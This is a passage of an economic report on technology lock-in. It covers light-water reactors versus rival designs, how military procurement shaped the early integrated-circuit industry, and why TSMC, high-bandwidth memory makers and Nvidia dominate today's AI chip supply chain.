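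### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan describes light-water reactors as inferior to other technologies, partly on the basis of load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Heavy-water reactors had a better average load factor than light-water ones. The AGR, a British gas-cooled design, started poorly but from the mid-1980s looked more reliable than other types, which suggests how much a design can improve after a poor start if people keep building it.

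These comparisons don't separate the reactor's design from how well it was run. Cowan says his load factors do not control for differences in regulation. When he averages the results by country instead of by reactor, light water does much better, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* (Lester, 1993) compares light-water plants in the United States and France and finds that the structure of the industry strongly affected how much operators learned from experience. American plants were at a disadvantage because utilities had bought several variants and seldom had several reactors on one site. In Canada, one utility, Ontario Hydro, ran most of the heavy-water reactors on a few sites, which may explain some of their good record.

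The cost evidence from the 1950s is no more decisive. Cowan cites a summary of early studies in which a light-water design had the cheapest electricity, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a sodium-graphite design had the most expensive, at 1.03 cents. According to the summary, even this difference might be within the margin of error.

Gillespie and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that a superior rival lost to light water. Light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both the AEC's experiments and its demonstration plants, and the agency concentrated on them after rival designs failed in the second round of demonstrations. The AEC picked the best design if those results reflect the designs themselves, but light water had years of naval development behind it before the trials. A few failures could also lead a reasonable planner to drop a good design too early. The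 trials show that light water was ahead by then, but not which design would have been best after equal development.

Cowan accepts that nobody can prove that light-water reactors are inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor, but nobody can observe how a discarded reactor design would have turned out after forty years of use.

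Arthur's model is also hard to apply here because it assumes that a design becomes more attractive as people buy it, and American nuclear plants became more expensive. Those completed after 1975 took more than twice as long to build, on average, as earlier ones, and those completed after 1985 cost more than three times as much as their predecessors. Cowan cites an estimate that what builders learned from the first completed plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that the second cut it by another 4 percent. But tighter safety rules, larger and more complex designs and inexperienced utilities probably outweighed these savings, although Gillespie and colleagues could not separate the causes.

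So light water probably spread more because utilities expected construction to get cheaper than because it was getting cheaper. Arthur allows for this, since he thinks expectations about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling even when they have very little basis.

### When does lock-in count as a mistake?

Even if heavy water would have been better, Liebowitz and Margolis would still ask whether anyone made an avoidable error. An early choice often has lasting effects without doing any harm. Sometimes it turns out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen at the time, and they do not regard this as inefficiency in any meaningful sense. For them, lock-in is harmful only if people knew of a better alternative, could feasibly have adopted it, and did not. They argue that the theory behind such cases rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions", because people who can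 see a better option have a reason to find a way to switch.

This is a good objection to many popular examples. Arthur called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned a rival layout reportedly 35 percent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the accuracy of this story, and Lewin reviewed the dispute and largely sided with them.

The critics' argument against lock-in is less convincing for reactors. Their remedy, selling the better product below cost at first, requires an owner who can recover the losses later, but in Arthur's model anyone can use either technology. When technologies do have owners, the leader can sell below cost too, as GE and Westinghouse did with their turnkey plants. The critics' evidence is also mainly about private buyers. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior technologies "in private markets" and added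 that less is known about other settings, which would include a navy choosing a submarine engine or an agency choosing which reactors to fund.

The hardest question is whether ignorance excuses an early choice of design, since the choice itself may keep people from learning how well the alternatives work. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that it is unfair to blame a utility in 1965 for not knowing how heavy water would perform in 1985. But a government in 1955 could have recognized that it did not know how the designs would perform, and could have paid to keep more of them under test. That would have been a gamble, since most of the extra designs would probably have failed, as several that the AEC funded did.

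### A test for harmful lock-in

Anyone who claims that an industry is stuck with the wrong technology should be able to say what the alternative was, who knew of it, and what switching would have cost. They should also say what date each answer applies to, because the answers change as the industry grows.

The alternative has to be a particular design that someone could have built at the time. Listing the winner's faults is not enough, nor is comparing a finished product with the promise of an unfinished one. For light-water reactors, the best candidate is the heavy-water reactor, because Canada built many of them and ran them well.

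The useful evidence of what people knew at the time is what engineers and buyers wrote before the outcome was clear. In the mid-1950s, the experts disagreed, and their cost estimates were too rough to settle the matter. By the 1980s, heavy-water reactors had a long operating record. If people knew too little when they chose, the next question is whether anyone could have found out more at a reasonable price.

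Switching technologies means paying for new factories, training and regulations as well as the machine itself. Before Shippingport, the United States could have switched to another reactor design for roughly the price of a different demonstration plant. By 1975, American utilities had ordered more than 220 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, nearly all of it from light-water reactors, and regulators had written their rules around that design. Nuclear Engineering International observes that accidents and cost overruns turned governments and utilities away from nuclear power rather than toward other kinds of reactor. It suggests that a new design might do better to start in a niche, such as industrial heat, where it can build a track record without first having to displace light-water reactors.

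By these standards, the navy's early orders very probably shaped the industry, but the case that they did avoidable harm is weak. When switching was cheap, nobody knew enough to justify it, and by the time heavy-water reactors had a good record, switching was very expensive. A utility keeps a reactor for decades, while AI developers buy new accelerators every few years, so a rival chip supplier gets many more chances to win them over. Developers could still be locked in if changing chips meant replacing other things too.

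## Did military buying shape the chip industry?

The US government was also the first big customer for chips. Engineers first called them integrated circuits because each combined parts that had been separate. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working one by hand in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a way to manufacture them the next year. For the first few years, hardly anyone but the armed forces and NASA bought them. Yet new companies kept entering the chip business and several overtook the old ones, whereas the navy's reactor orders had left civilians with one design and two main suppliers.

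### A growing customer with a shrinking share

*Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper (Slomovic, 1988), gives the usual figures for American shipments of integrated circuits, in millions of dollars. The government column includes shipments to NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA as well as the armed forces.

| Year | All shipments | To the government | To everyone else | Government share |
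|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years. The government's share fell anyway, because other buyers went from nothing to $197 million.

The government's share of sales is less certain than the totals. The economist John Tilton had to estimate government purchases up to 1964. A trade magazine's survey of manufacturers for Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put total sales in 1964 at $40 million, almost the same as in the table, but the military share at about 65 percent. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) includes a series in which the government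 bought 55 percent of the $79 million sold in 1965. Differences in classification may explain part of the gap, since a chip that went into a computer for the Air Force could count as a sale to the government or to the computer industry. All the sources show the share falling quickly.

Prices fell quickly too. Many of the first circuits cost more than $100 each. By late 1965, according to Electronics World, a circuit that had cost $4 a year earlier often cost a dollar. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written in about 1965, implies a similar fall of about three-quarters in the average price during 1964, when producers shipped four times as many units but their quarterly revenue stayed fairly steady. Some of that fall came from selling a cheaper grade. Electronics (1964) reported that Fairchild's low-priced industrial circuits matched its military ones except in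 the range of temperatures they could stand.

By then chips had begun to appeal to customers who did not care about weight. Fairchild sold a circuit with four transistors and six resistors for 99 cents. The separate parts would have cost about $1.50, and a finished circuit made from them about $6.

### What Apollo and Minuteman II bought

Few private buyers wanted the earliest chips, which were slow and cost many times as much as the handful of components they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided not to use them in its new System/360 computers. Rocket designers had a better reason to pay. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Air Force wanted the missile to fly farther,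 and lighter electronics could extend its range without a new propulsion system.

Each Apollo computer used about 4,000 copies of one simple logic circuit. The project consumed 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the chip. The total of $4 million to $6 million was about a twentieth of the $111 million that the government spent on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1965. Yet the museum calls Apollo the largest user up to 1965, so demand must have been spread over many projects. The Minuteman II missile then overtook it. Autonetics, its guidance contractor, bought $16 million worth of circuits in 1965, a fifth of all American shipments that year. Texas Instruments designed custom circuits for the missile (22 by one of the museum's accounts, 13 by another), and Westinghouse and Clevite developed others.

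In dollars, the Apollo Moon program contributed too little to justify the popular belief that it created the chip industry. It probably did more for the chip's reputation. Fairchild soon told the trade press that engineers at MIT, who designed Apollo's computer, had run the company's circuits for over 50 million hours without a failure.

Military orders also helped producers cut their costs. Tilton estimated that the production cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Suppose a company has made 10,000 circuits and gets an order for 200,000 more. Its total output doubles more than four times, and at Tilton's rates its unit cost falls by 60 to 80 percent. For a company that had already made 10 million, the same order would lower unit cost by 1 percent or less. The government also paid high prices for the first units, advanced money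 while work was in progress and told producers which parts failed.

Government research money had a poorer record. The Army spent $26 million on stacked modules of separate components, the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force backed a vaguer idea called molecular electronics. Kilby's invention fit none of these programs, and he made it without government funds. Air Force Systems Command, which had an interest in claiming credit, attributes the chip's rapid progress to its own planning and management. Its most useful decision was probably to support Kilby's approach once he had shown that it worked, starting with a $1.15 million contract to Texas Instruments. Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize, because it gave Texas Instruments a reason to risk its own money.

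Civilian customers would very likely have bought chips eventually without Apollo or Minuteman II. Texas Instruments saw the chips' commercial potential from the start, and in 1964 a young company, Scientific Data Systems, shipped a computer that used them. But IBM did not ship one until 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Without the military orders, producers would have faced the expensive early years with few customers. The orders probably brought the civilian market forward by several years, though nobody can say how many.

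### How new companies got in

Mowery argues that the way the government bought chips mattered as well as the amount. In 1959, companies new to semiconductors, such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of all semiconductor sales. Research money went mostly to established electronics companies, but the military was much more willing to buy from newcomers, including companies that had hardly ever supplied it. In Western Europe, defense ministries gave most of their research money and orders to their usual suppliers.

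An untried company might fail to deliver or go out of business, so the military required a second source, another American producer that could make an identical part. The original maker had to give that producer its design and enough knowledge of its process for the copy to behave the same way. This helped a rival, but Slomovic notes that young companies often welcomed it. Customers were more willing to build a product around a newcomer's chip if a larger company could also supply it. A newcomer could also earn money by making another company's chip while it looked for buyers for its own.

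Patents did little to keep newcomers out. The telephone company AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, faced an antitrust suit from 1949. It settled in 1956 and licensed its semiconductor patents at nominal rates to anyone who wanted them, asking for access to the licensees' patents in return. The military had also helped spread knowledge of the transistor. After Bell Labs held a symposium on it in 1951, the government paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings.

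These policies all worked at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The antitrust settlement would have opened AT&T's patents even if the armed forces had bought nothing, but it would not have given a new company its first large order. Those first orders are the part of Mowery's argument that concerns procurement most directly.

The resulting industry was open but had clear leaders. In 1964 Texas Instruments and Fairchild together held half the market, Motorola and Westinghouse had close to 20 percent, and about twenty other companies had the rest. If the companies in each group were the same size, that gives an HHI of about 1,500, less than half the figure for American aluminum smelting in 1955. The leaders also changed. Five of the ten largest American makers of integrated circuits in 1975 had not been among the ten largest semiconductor companies in 1965.

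### Which kinds of purchase open an industry?

The Air Force, like the navy with its reactor, chose a technology rather than leaving the choice to the market. But Rickover settled on light water early, while the Air Force started from a need for lighter and more reliable electronics. For Minuteman II, Autonetics considered thin films and the Army's modules before recommending integrated circuits, which the Air Force accepted even though they had come from outside its own research program. An early choice of circuit also mattered less than an early choice of reactor, because chip makers could design a new circuit every few years.

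Second-source rules give buyers another producer, but they also spread a single design, because the parts must be identical. In nuclear power, Westinghouse and General Electric both sold light-water reactors, and their competition did nothing to help heavy-water reactors. A government that wants to keep rival designs in use has to buy more than one of them, which costs more than paying two companies to make the same thing.

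A purchase is most likely to open an industry if the buyer specifies performance, accepts bids from newcomers and orders enough to support several producers. It also helps if civilians want something similar. Fairchild, for example, could sell nearly the same circuit to a missile contractor and a factory. Buyers close an industry when they fix the design early, rely on their usual contractors or ask for features that only they need, and secrecy can have the same effect. Bell Labs was so worried that the military would classify the transistor that it kept the device from the armed forces until a week before the public announcement.

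A second-source rule would also be harder to enforce for today's best chips than it was in the 1960s, because a second foundry would need its own version of the design as well as a capable fab.

### VHSIC and SEMATECH

By 1978 the government was buying only 10 percent of the integrated circuits sold in the United States. It was also difficult to supply. Military chips had to withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making them for the whole life of a weapon, long after commercial buyers had moved on to newer ones. Orders rose and fell unpredictably. Chip makers put their best engineers on commercial products, and by the 1970s the chips in weapons often lagged behind those in civilian equipment.

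The Defense Department tried to catch up through the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program, which began in 1980. The department paid defense contractors, some of them teamed with chip makers, to develop fast chips for weapons. Officials had planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the program took ten years and cost nearly $900 million.

Assessments of VHSIC differ. The chairman of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, wrote in a foreword to the board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* that it was one of the department's two or three most important technology programs. Mowery says that it failed to meet its objectives. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, finds that it produced no major advances but credits it with pushing American chip makers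 toward long-term research.

Slomovic's account from 1988 helps explain the disagreement. The first chips met their technical goal, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of 1979, but by then only one system, the F-111D jet, was getting them. The chips were expensive, and managers of weapons programs did not want to risk untried technology. The department had paid for the invention without making sure its own buyers would order the chips. This was almost the reverse of what happened with Minuteman II.

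VHSIC also lacked the link to civilian sales that had helped in the 1960s. The department restricted commercial use of the technology because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy it. The contractors, who had invested about $300 million of their own money, wanted to sell to civilians and keep their methods from rivals. Intel refused to take part and went on developing commercial chips. The program also absorbed virtually all of the department's spending on silicon research in the 1980s, according to the Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), and most of that support stopped when VHSIC ended.

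By the late 1980s, officials were more worried about Japanese competition and tried to help the commercial industry directly. SEMATECH, founded in 1987, was a consortium of fourteen companies with more than 80 percent of American chip-making capacity. The government initially paid half of its $200 million annual budget. The members were supposed to develop better manufacturing methods together, but they were competitors and would not share their most valuable know-how. So SEMATECH turned to helping chip makers work with their equipment suppliers.

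This worked better, although some important equipment makers still went out of business, and members did not always buy the machines they had helped develop. American chip and equipment makers began to regain market share by the early 1990s. Mowery attributes much of this recovery to the decline of Japanese producers and the rise of South Korean and Taiwanese ones, which bought American equipment. The best evidence in SEMATECH's favor is that its members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in the mid-1990s.

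### A small customer looks for a trusted supplier

After SEMATECH, the Defense Department mainly wanted a chipmaker it could trust. In 2004 it set up the Trusted Foundry Program, and it later signed a ten-year contract making IBM its only provider of secure foundry services. IBM then decided to leave chip manufacturing and in 2015 sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The department had to transfer the contract to GlobalFoundries' American branch.

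In the 1960s, suppliers changed their plans to win military orders. By 2018, the Pentagon's business was not enough to keep GlobalFoundries, its trusted foundry, at the leading edge. That year the company stopped developing processes more advanced than its 12-nanometer generation, so the Pentagon lost its guaranteed access to leading-edge chips. In 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries another ten-year contract, for older kinds of chips.

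Good figures for defense's share of chip demand are harder to find for today than for 1965. Slomovic cites an estimate of 7 percent for the mid-1980s, and Mowery puts the military share of American integrated circuit sales below 10 percent by the 1990s. The figure often quoted for recent years, 1 or 2 percent, is plausible given how much commercial demand has grown, but it is rough.

Even with 10 percent of the market, the government could not steer the development of the most advanced chips through ordinary purchases. A producer that lost all its military orders would keep most of its customers, and winning those orders would add little to the experience it already gets from commercial work. The department can still get things the market does not provide, such as secure production lines or continued supplies of old chips, but it has to cover much of the cost itself, as it did with its $3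 billion award to Intel in 2024.

The government has more influence over technologies that do not yet have many civilian buyers. Blessing credits the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with speeding up the use of gallium nitride, a semiconductor for radio equipment, through a program that began in 2001. Starting in 1996, DARPA also paid for university research that led to the FinFET, a transistor design that helped chip makers keep shrinking their circuits.

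## Why do so few firms make advanced chips?

About two dozen American companies sold integrated circuits in 1964. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge processors, and TSMC makes most of the ones that other companies order. The change comes mostly from how companies make and sell chips. Military buying can't explain it, since the military's share of the market had shrunk to less than a tenth by the 1990s.

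### How concentrated is the supply chain?

The HHI, the sum of squared market shares, allows a comparison between the layers of the chain. In high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix has about 57 percent of sales, and Samsung and Micron have about 22 and 21 percent:

HHI = 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Squaring market shares gives more weight to large sellers. Three companies of equal size would score only 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for this memory. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

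The economist Piyush Akimitsu used the index in *Artificial Intelligence* to compare the layers of the AI supply chain, with figures as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
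| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Concentration rises steeply along the supply chain from AI models back to the machines that print the chips. It is almost as high for gallium, a metal nearly all of which comes from China. The ranking is probably right, but the individual numbers are less reliable. They come from a working paper by a single author, Akimitsu, and several are market researchers' estimates. The packaging figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's own method, so TSMC was almost bound to have most of it. For leading-edge fabrication, Akimitsu gives no concentration index, only a 92 percent share for Taiwan based on a 2021 report.

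### How much of the market does TSMC have?

A pure-play foundry makes chips only for other companies. Counterpoint Research, which includes Samsung's foundry business in this market, put TSMC's share of revenue at 73 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 75 percent in the third. That quarter ended on September 30, so its figure may still change, although Counterpoint has not revised its recent TSMC figures in later updates. Samsung had 6.4 percent, China's SMIC 5 percent, Taiwan's UMC 4 percent and GlobalFoundries 3 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is about 5,700 for these shares, up from about 4,400 in the second quarter of 2024, when TSMC had 65 percent.

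Counterpoint also measures a much broader market, including companies that make their own non-memory chips and companies that package and test chips. TSMC had 38 percent of that market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, Zeng (2026) forecasts a 44 percent share for TSMC in 2026, apparently using a similar definition of the market.

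TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) uses a third definition, between the other two, which counts pure-play foundries and the foundry sales of companies that also make their own chips. Its growth forecast implies that this market was worth about $196 billion in 2025. TSMC's revenue that year, 38 percent of $320 billion, would be roughly 60 percent of the market. The share is imprecise because it combines estimates from two trackers.

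TSMC's share of the work that a company with a new accelerator could place is probably higher than 75 percent, because these markets include firms that could not take the order. The broad market includes Texas Instruments, which does not make accelerators for anyone, and the narrow one includes UMC and GlobalFoundries, which have no leading-edge process.

### The cost of each new generation

To stay at the leading edge, a chip maker has to develop a new process every few years and equip fabs to run it. Much of the development cost is the same however many chips the company sells. Suppose that developing a process costs $10 billion. TSMC's target for its 3-nanometer process is 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng. Over four years that comes to almost 8 million wafers, so TSMC would have to recover about $1,300 from each. A company making 20,000 wafers a month would have to recover more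 than $10,000 from each.

The fabs cost even more. TSMC planned to invest about $56 billion in 2026, roughly three times the annual revenue of Intel's foundry division at its late-2025 rate. A company with few customers can't keep up with that spending for long unless another business or a government pays for it, and GlobalFoundries stopped trying in 2018.

Rising fixed costs explain why few firms make leading-edge chips, but not why TSMC is pulling ahead of the others. A bigger market can support more producers, and Counterpoint found that pure-play foundry revenue grew 36 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If fixed costs were the only cause, that growth should have made room for Samsung, but Samsung's share fell.

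### Learning to make chips that work

Yield is the share of chips that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so yield strongly affects the cost of each good chip. When a new memory chip first went into production, as many as 90 percent of the chips could be faulty, and with experience that share could fall below 10 percent. A maker that cut the faulty share from 90 to 10 percent would get nine times as many good chips from each wafer.

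Economists write the learning curve as a formula:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32 and each doubling reduces unit cost to 80 percent of its previous level. A company with four times its rival's cumulative output is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the rival's.

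This assumes that companies learn only from their own output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested that assumption for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. They had quarterly prices and shipments for 32 companies and seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. Companies do not publish their unit costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price and each company's share, assuming that a larger share brings a larger profit margin. They then measured each company's experience as a weighted sum:

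experience = own output + 0.28 × (output of others in the same country) + 0.32 × (output abroad)

The estimated learning rate was 20 percent on average, and a company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that another company made. It hardly mattered whether the other company was foreign. But a company's competitors together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so a typical company still learned more from their production than from its own.

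These spillovers shrink the leader's advantage a good deal. If one company has four times the output of its rival, and each gets credit for 0.3 of the other's output, the leader's experience is 4 + 0.3 = 4.3 and the rival's is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The leader's unit cost is then about 81 percent of the rival's, compared with 64 percent without spillovers.

The average learning rate is more trustworthy than the rate for any one generation. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the average barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18 percent to about 1 percent and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19 to about 32 percent. Output rises as time passes throughout a chip's life, so their effects are hard to separate.

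Memory is also a simpler product than the chips that foundries make. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2024 paper, studies foundries through a survey of companies that design chips but have no fabs. The survey's 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 cover about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought worldwide. They give the price, quantity and technical features of each order, and the foundry's country but not its name. Goldberg and colleagues therefore treat each country as a single producer, which suits Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, better than the United States.

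The estimated learning rate depends heavily on what foundries are assumed to learn from. It is 4.5 percent if a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, 12.4 percent if it also learns from experience with its other technologies, and 22.3 percent if it learns from producers abroad as well.

The jump occurs because countries that entered late, such as China, started at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had, and their prices then fell slowly. A slow fall looks like little learning, unless the newcomers started so low because they had already learned from the leaders. Government subsidies in the first years of production would produce the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule out subsidies for China, but they see similar prices in other countries that entered late.

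The preferred estimate is that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of output abroad. With that weaker spillover, the leader's unit cost in the two-company example is about 70 percent of its rival's. The typical price of Taiwan's wafers would have been an estimated 9 percent higher if its producers had ignored the future savings from learning, the largest effect for any country. By giving up some profit early in a chip generation, TSMC wins orders that lower its later costs and deny its rivals experience.

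A leader can stay ahead through learning only if experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that carry-over mattered in only two of seven generations of DRAM, and concluded that a country's gains from promoting the industry might not last. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found widespread carry-over in EPROMs, a different type of memory chip. Goldberg and colleagues also found some carry-over between a foundry's technologies. Their result is more relevant to foundries than the memory-chip studies, though their survey ends before the 3-nanometer generation.

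*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields and costs. Making more chips does not raise yields by itself. A government that buys many chips gives a producer the chance to learn, but engineers still have to find out why chips fail.

### Why customers gather at one foundry

In the 1970s and 1980s, most chip companies designed and made their own products. TSMC, which the Taiwanese government helped set up in 1987, offered to make chips that other companies designed. Employ America, an economic policy research group, points out that such contract manufacturers, called foundries, became economical once most companies used the same basic type of transistor and similar design rules. Companies without their own factories now make up about 90 percent of chip companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue,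 according to Goldberg and colleagues.

A foundry can fill one fab with orders from many customers whose sales rise and fall at different times. Its AI customers also benefit from the experience it gained filling phone makers' orders. According to Counterpoint, phones and PCs were driving the growth of TSMC's 3-nanometer process in late 2025, while Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs used an older 4-nanometer process. Intel has traditionally made mostly its own processors, so when those sell badly, its fabs have less work and it gains less manufacturing experience.

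Customers also invest in a particular foundry's process. To move a finished design to another foundry, engineers would have to redo much of the layout and test it again. Tom's Hardware reports that switching becomes especially costly for a customer that buys both wafers and packaging from TSMC. Nvidia reportedly reserved more than 60 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2025 and 2026.

TSMC's average price per wafer rose by about 16 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, and its market share was still growing at the end of that period. Part of the price increase came from a shift to more advanced wafers, which cost more to make and are worth more to the buyer. Customers may also have stayed because no one else could offer the same yield and volume, which would be a reason to choose TSMC even if switching were free. The rise in price and market share therefore doesn't prove that customers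 are trapped.

The investment in a design also ties a customer to its foundry for only a few years. A customer moving to a new chip generation has to redo much of its design whichever foundry it picks, so rival foundries can compete for the work each time. Tesla's $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Samsung shows that a large customer can take advanced work to a foundry other than TSMC.

### Engineers, suppliers and EUV machines

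A fab also gains from having suppliers and experienced engineers nearby. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it and is lost when the company moves the process to another fab. TSMC does most of its work in Taiwan, and ASE, the largest independent packaging company, is also Taiwanese.

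Irwin and Klenow, though, did not find that memory chip makers learn more from domestic rivals than from foreign ones, as they should if it were crucial to be near other chip makers. They also quote IBM engineers who wrote in 1982 that plants in Vermont and Germany quickly shared every improvement in yield. A company can evidently transfer much of its know-how overseas if it makes the effort. Local suppliers and engineers therefore help to explain why TSMC's production stays in Taiwan more than why TSMC leads its rivals.

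TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV lithography machines from ASML, so the machines don't explain TSMC's lead over the other two. But any new competitor would have to pay for the same machines, and export controls keep Chinese companies from buying them. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, uses older machines to make its most advanced chips. It can make about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer process, an eighth of what TSMC aims to make on its far more advanced 3-nanometer process.

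### How earlier leaders lost their place

Early experience does not guarantee lasting dominance. American companies invented DRAM and led the memory market in the 1970s, but they no longer dominate it. Japanese companies overtook them in the 1980s with cheap finance and government coordination, and many American makers left the market for good. Employ America notes that Japan had an easier task than the American government had faced in the 1960s, because a large commercial market already existed. South Korean companies then challenged the Japanese in the 1990s.

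New companies could start making DRAM partly because little experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Seven companies entered with the 64-kilobit generation without having made the previous one, and five others dropped out. DRAM was also a standard product, so a computer maker could replace a Japanese chip with a cheaper Korean one without redesigning the computer.

Trade policy probably helped the Koreans too. In 1986 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to restrain its producers. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of chips the agreement had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese firms' costs.

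The leaders changed, but the number of producers kept falling. Of the 32 companies that Irwin and Klenow studied, 16 were American, 10 Japanese, 3 South Korean and 3 European. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory today, two of them South Korean and one American.

The leading companies in lithography have also changed. Japan's Nikon and Canon displaced the American companies GCA and Perkin-Elmer in the 1980s, and ASML passed both Japanese companies in the 2000s. ASML then spent years working with its suppliers, with financial help from its customers, and became the only company to bring an EUV machine to market, which gave it a monopoly.

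Intel's fall is the closest precedent for a challenge to TSMC. Intel had the most advanced processes for decades, earned large profits and had more experience with fast processors than anyone. It then fell years behind schedule with its 10-nanometer process, and TSMC took the lead in the late 2010s. A leader can therefore lose its place by getting one difficult generation wrong. Employ America blames an American policy of paying for research while companies cut back on factories. That may explain why the United States had no other company ready to take Intel's place, but it doesn't explain Intel's own fall well, since Intel never stopped building fabs.

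### Is TSMC getting harder to overtake?

The industry calls its newest processes the 2-nanometer class, though the label no longer refers to the size of any part of the transistor. Intel and Samsung reached the market with these processes before TSMC. According to TechInsights, Intel's Panther Lake processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone chip both arrived in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first 2-nanometer product was not due until the third.

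Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600 are early products that Intel and Samsung designed themselves, so they do not show that either company can supply others. A company can accept a poor yield on its own chip that an outside customer would refuse to pay for. Tom's Hardware reported in early 2026 that Samsung's 2-nanometer yield was still below 50 percent and that Intel's 18A process, which makes Panther Lake, would not reach the industry's usual yields until 2027. These are outside estimates, because neither company publishes detailed yields.

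Both companies have since made some progress. In March 2026 Zeng described Samsung's yield as gradually improving and listed orders from Tesla and an order for the Groq 3 LPU, an Nvidia accelerator. Large American customers had begun to evaluate a later version of Intel's process, though evaluation is still some way from an order. Demand should also help the challengers, because TSMC can't make enough advanced chips for everyone and its customers therefore have good reason to help a second producer succeed.

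So far this has not shown up in market shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint still said 2-nanometer yield was the key to Samsung winning advanced orders. Samsung's foundry revenue grew 6 percent from the previous quarter, while TSMC's grew 16 percent, partly because TSMC was expanding its own 2-nanometer production. Customers choose a process years before they sell chips made on it, so 2026 revenue mostly reflects decisions made before the new processes were proven.

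TSMC's lead looks harder to overturn than the lead in memory chips was. Foundry customers can't swap one supplier's chip for another's, more of a foundry's experience seems to carry over from one chip generation to the next, and far fewer companies can afford to try. Samsung and Intel could still catch up, because they already have the machines, engineers and a working process. A company starting from nothing would need all of these, as well as customers willing to wait for its yields to improve. The clearest sign that Intel or Samsung was catching up would be delivering a large accelerator order on time and at a good yield.

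## What ties buyers to a few suppliers of AI accelerators?

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC's fabs, but most of the computing power that AI companies buy comes from Nvidia. Many customers prefer its chips. Others might like to switch but have software written for Nvidia's hardware, can't get enough of a rival's chips, or rely on Nvidia for money. Each of these ties is much stronger for some buyers than for others.

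### How big is Nvidia's share?

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5 percent, leaving out smaller makers. Google had about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and China's Huawei 3 percent. These shares give an HHI, a measure of market concentration, of about 4,800, somewhat higher than for high-bandwidth memory.

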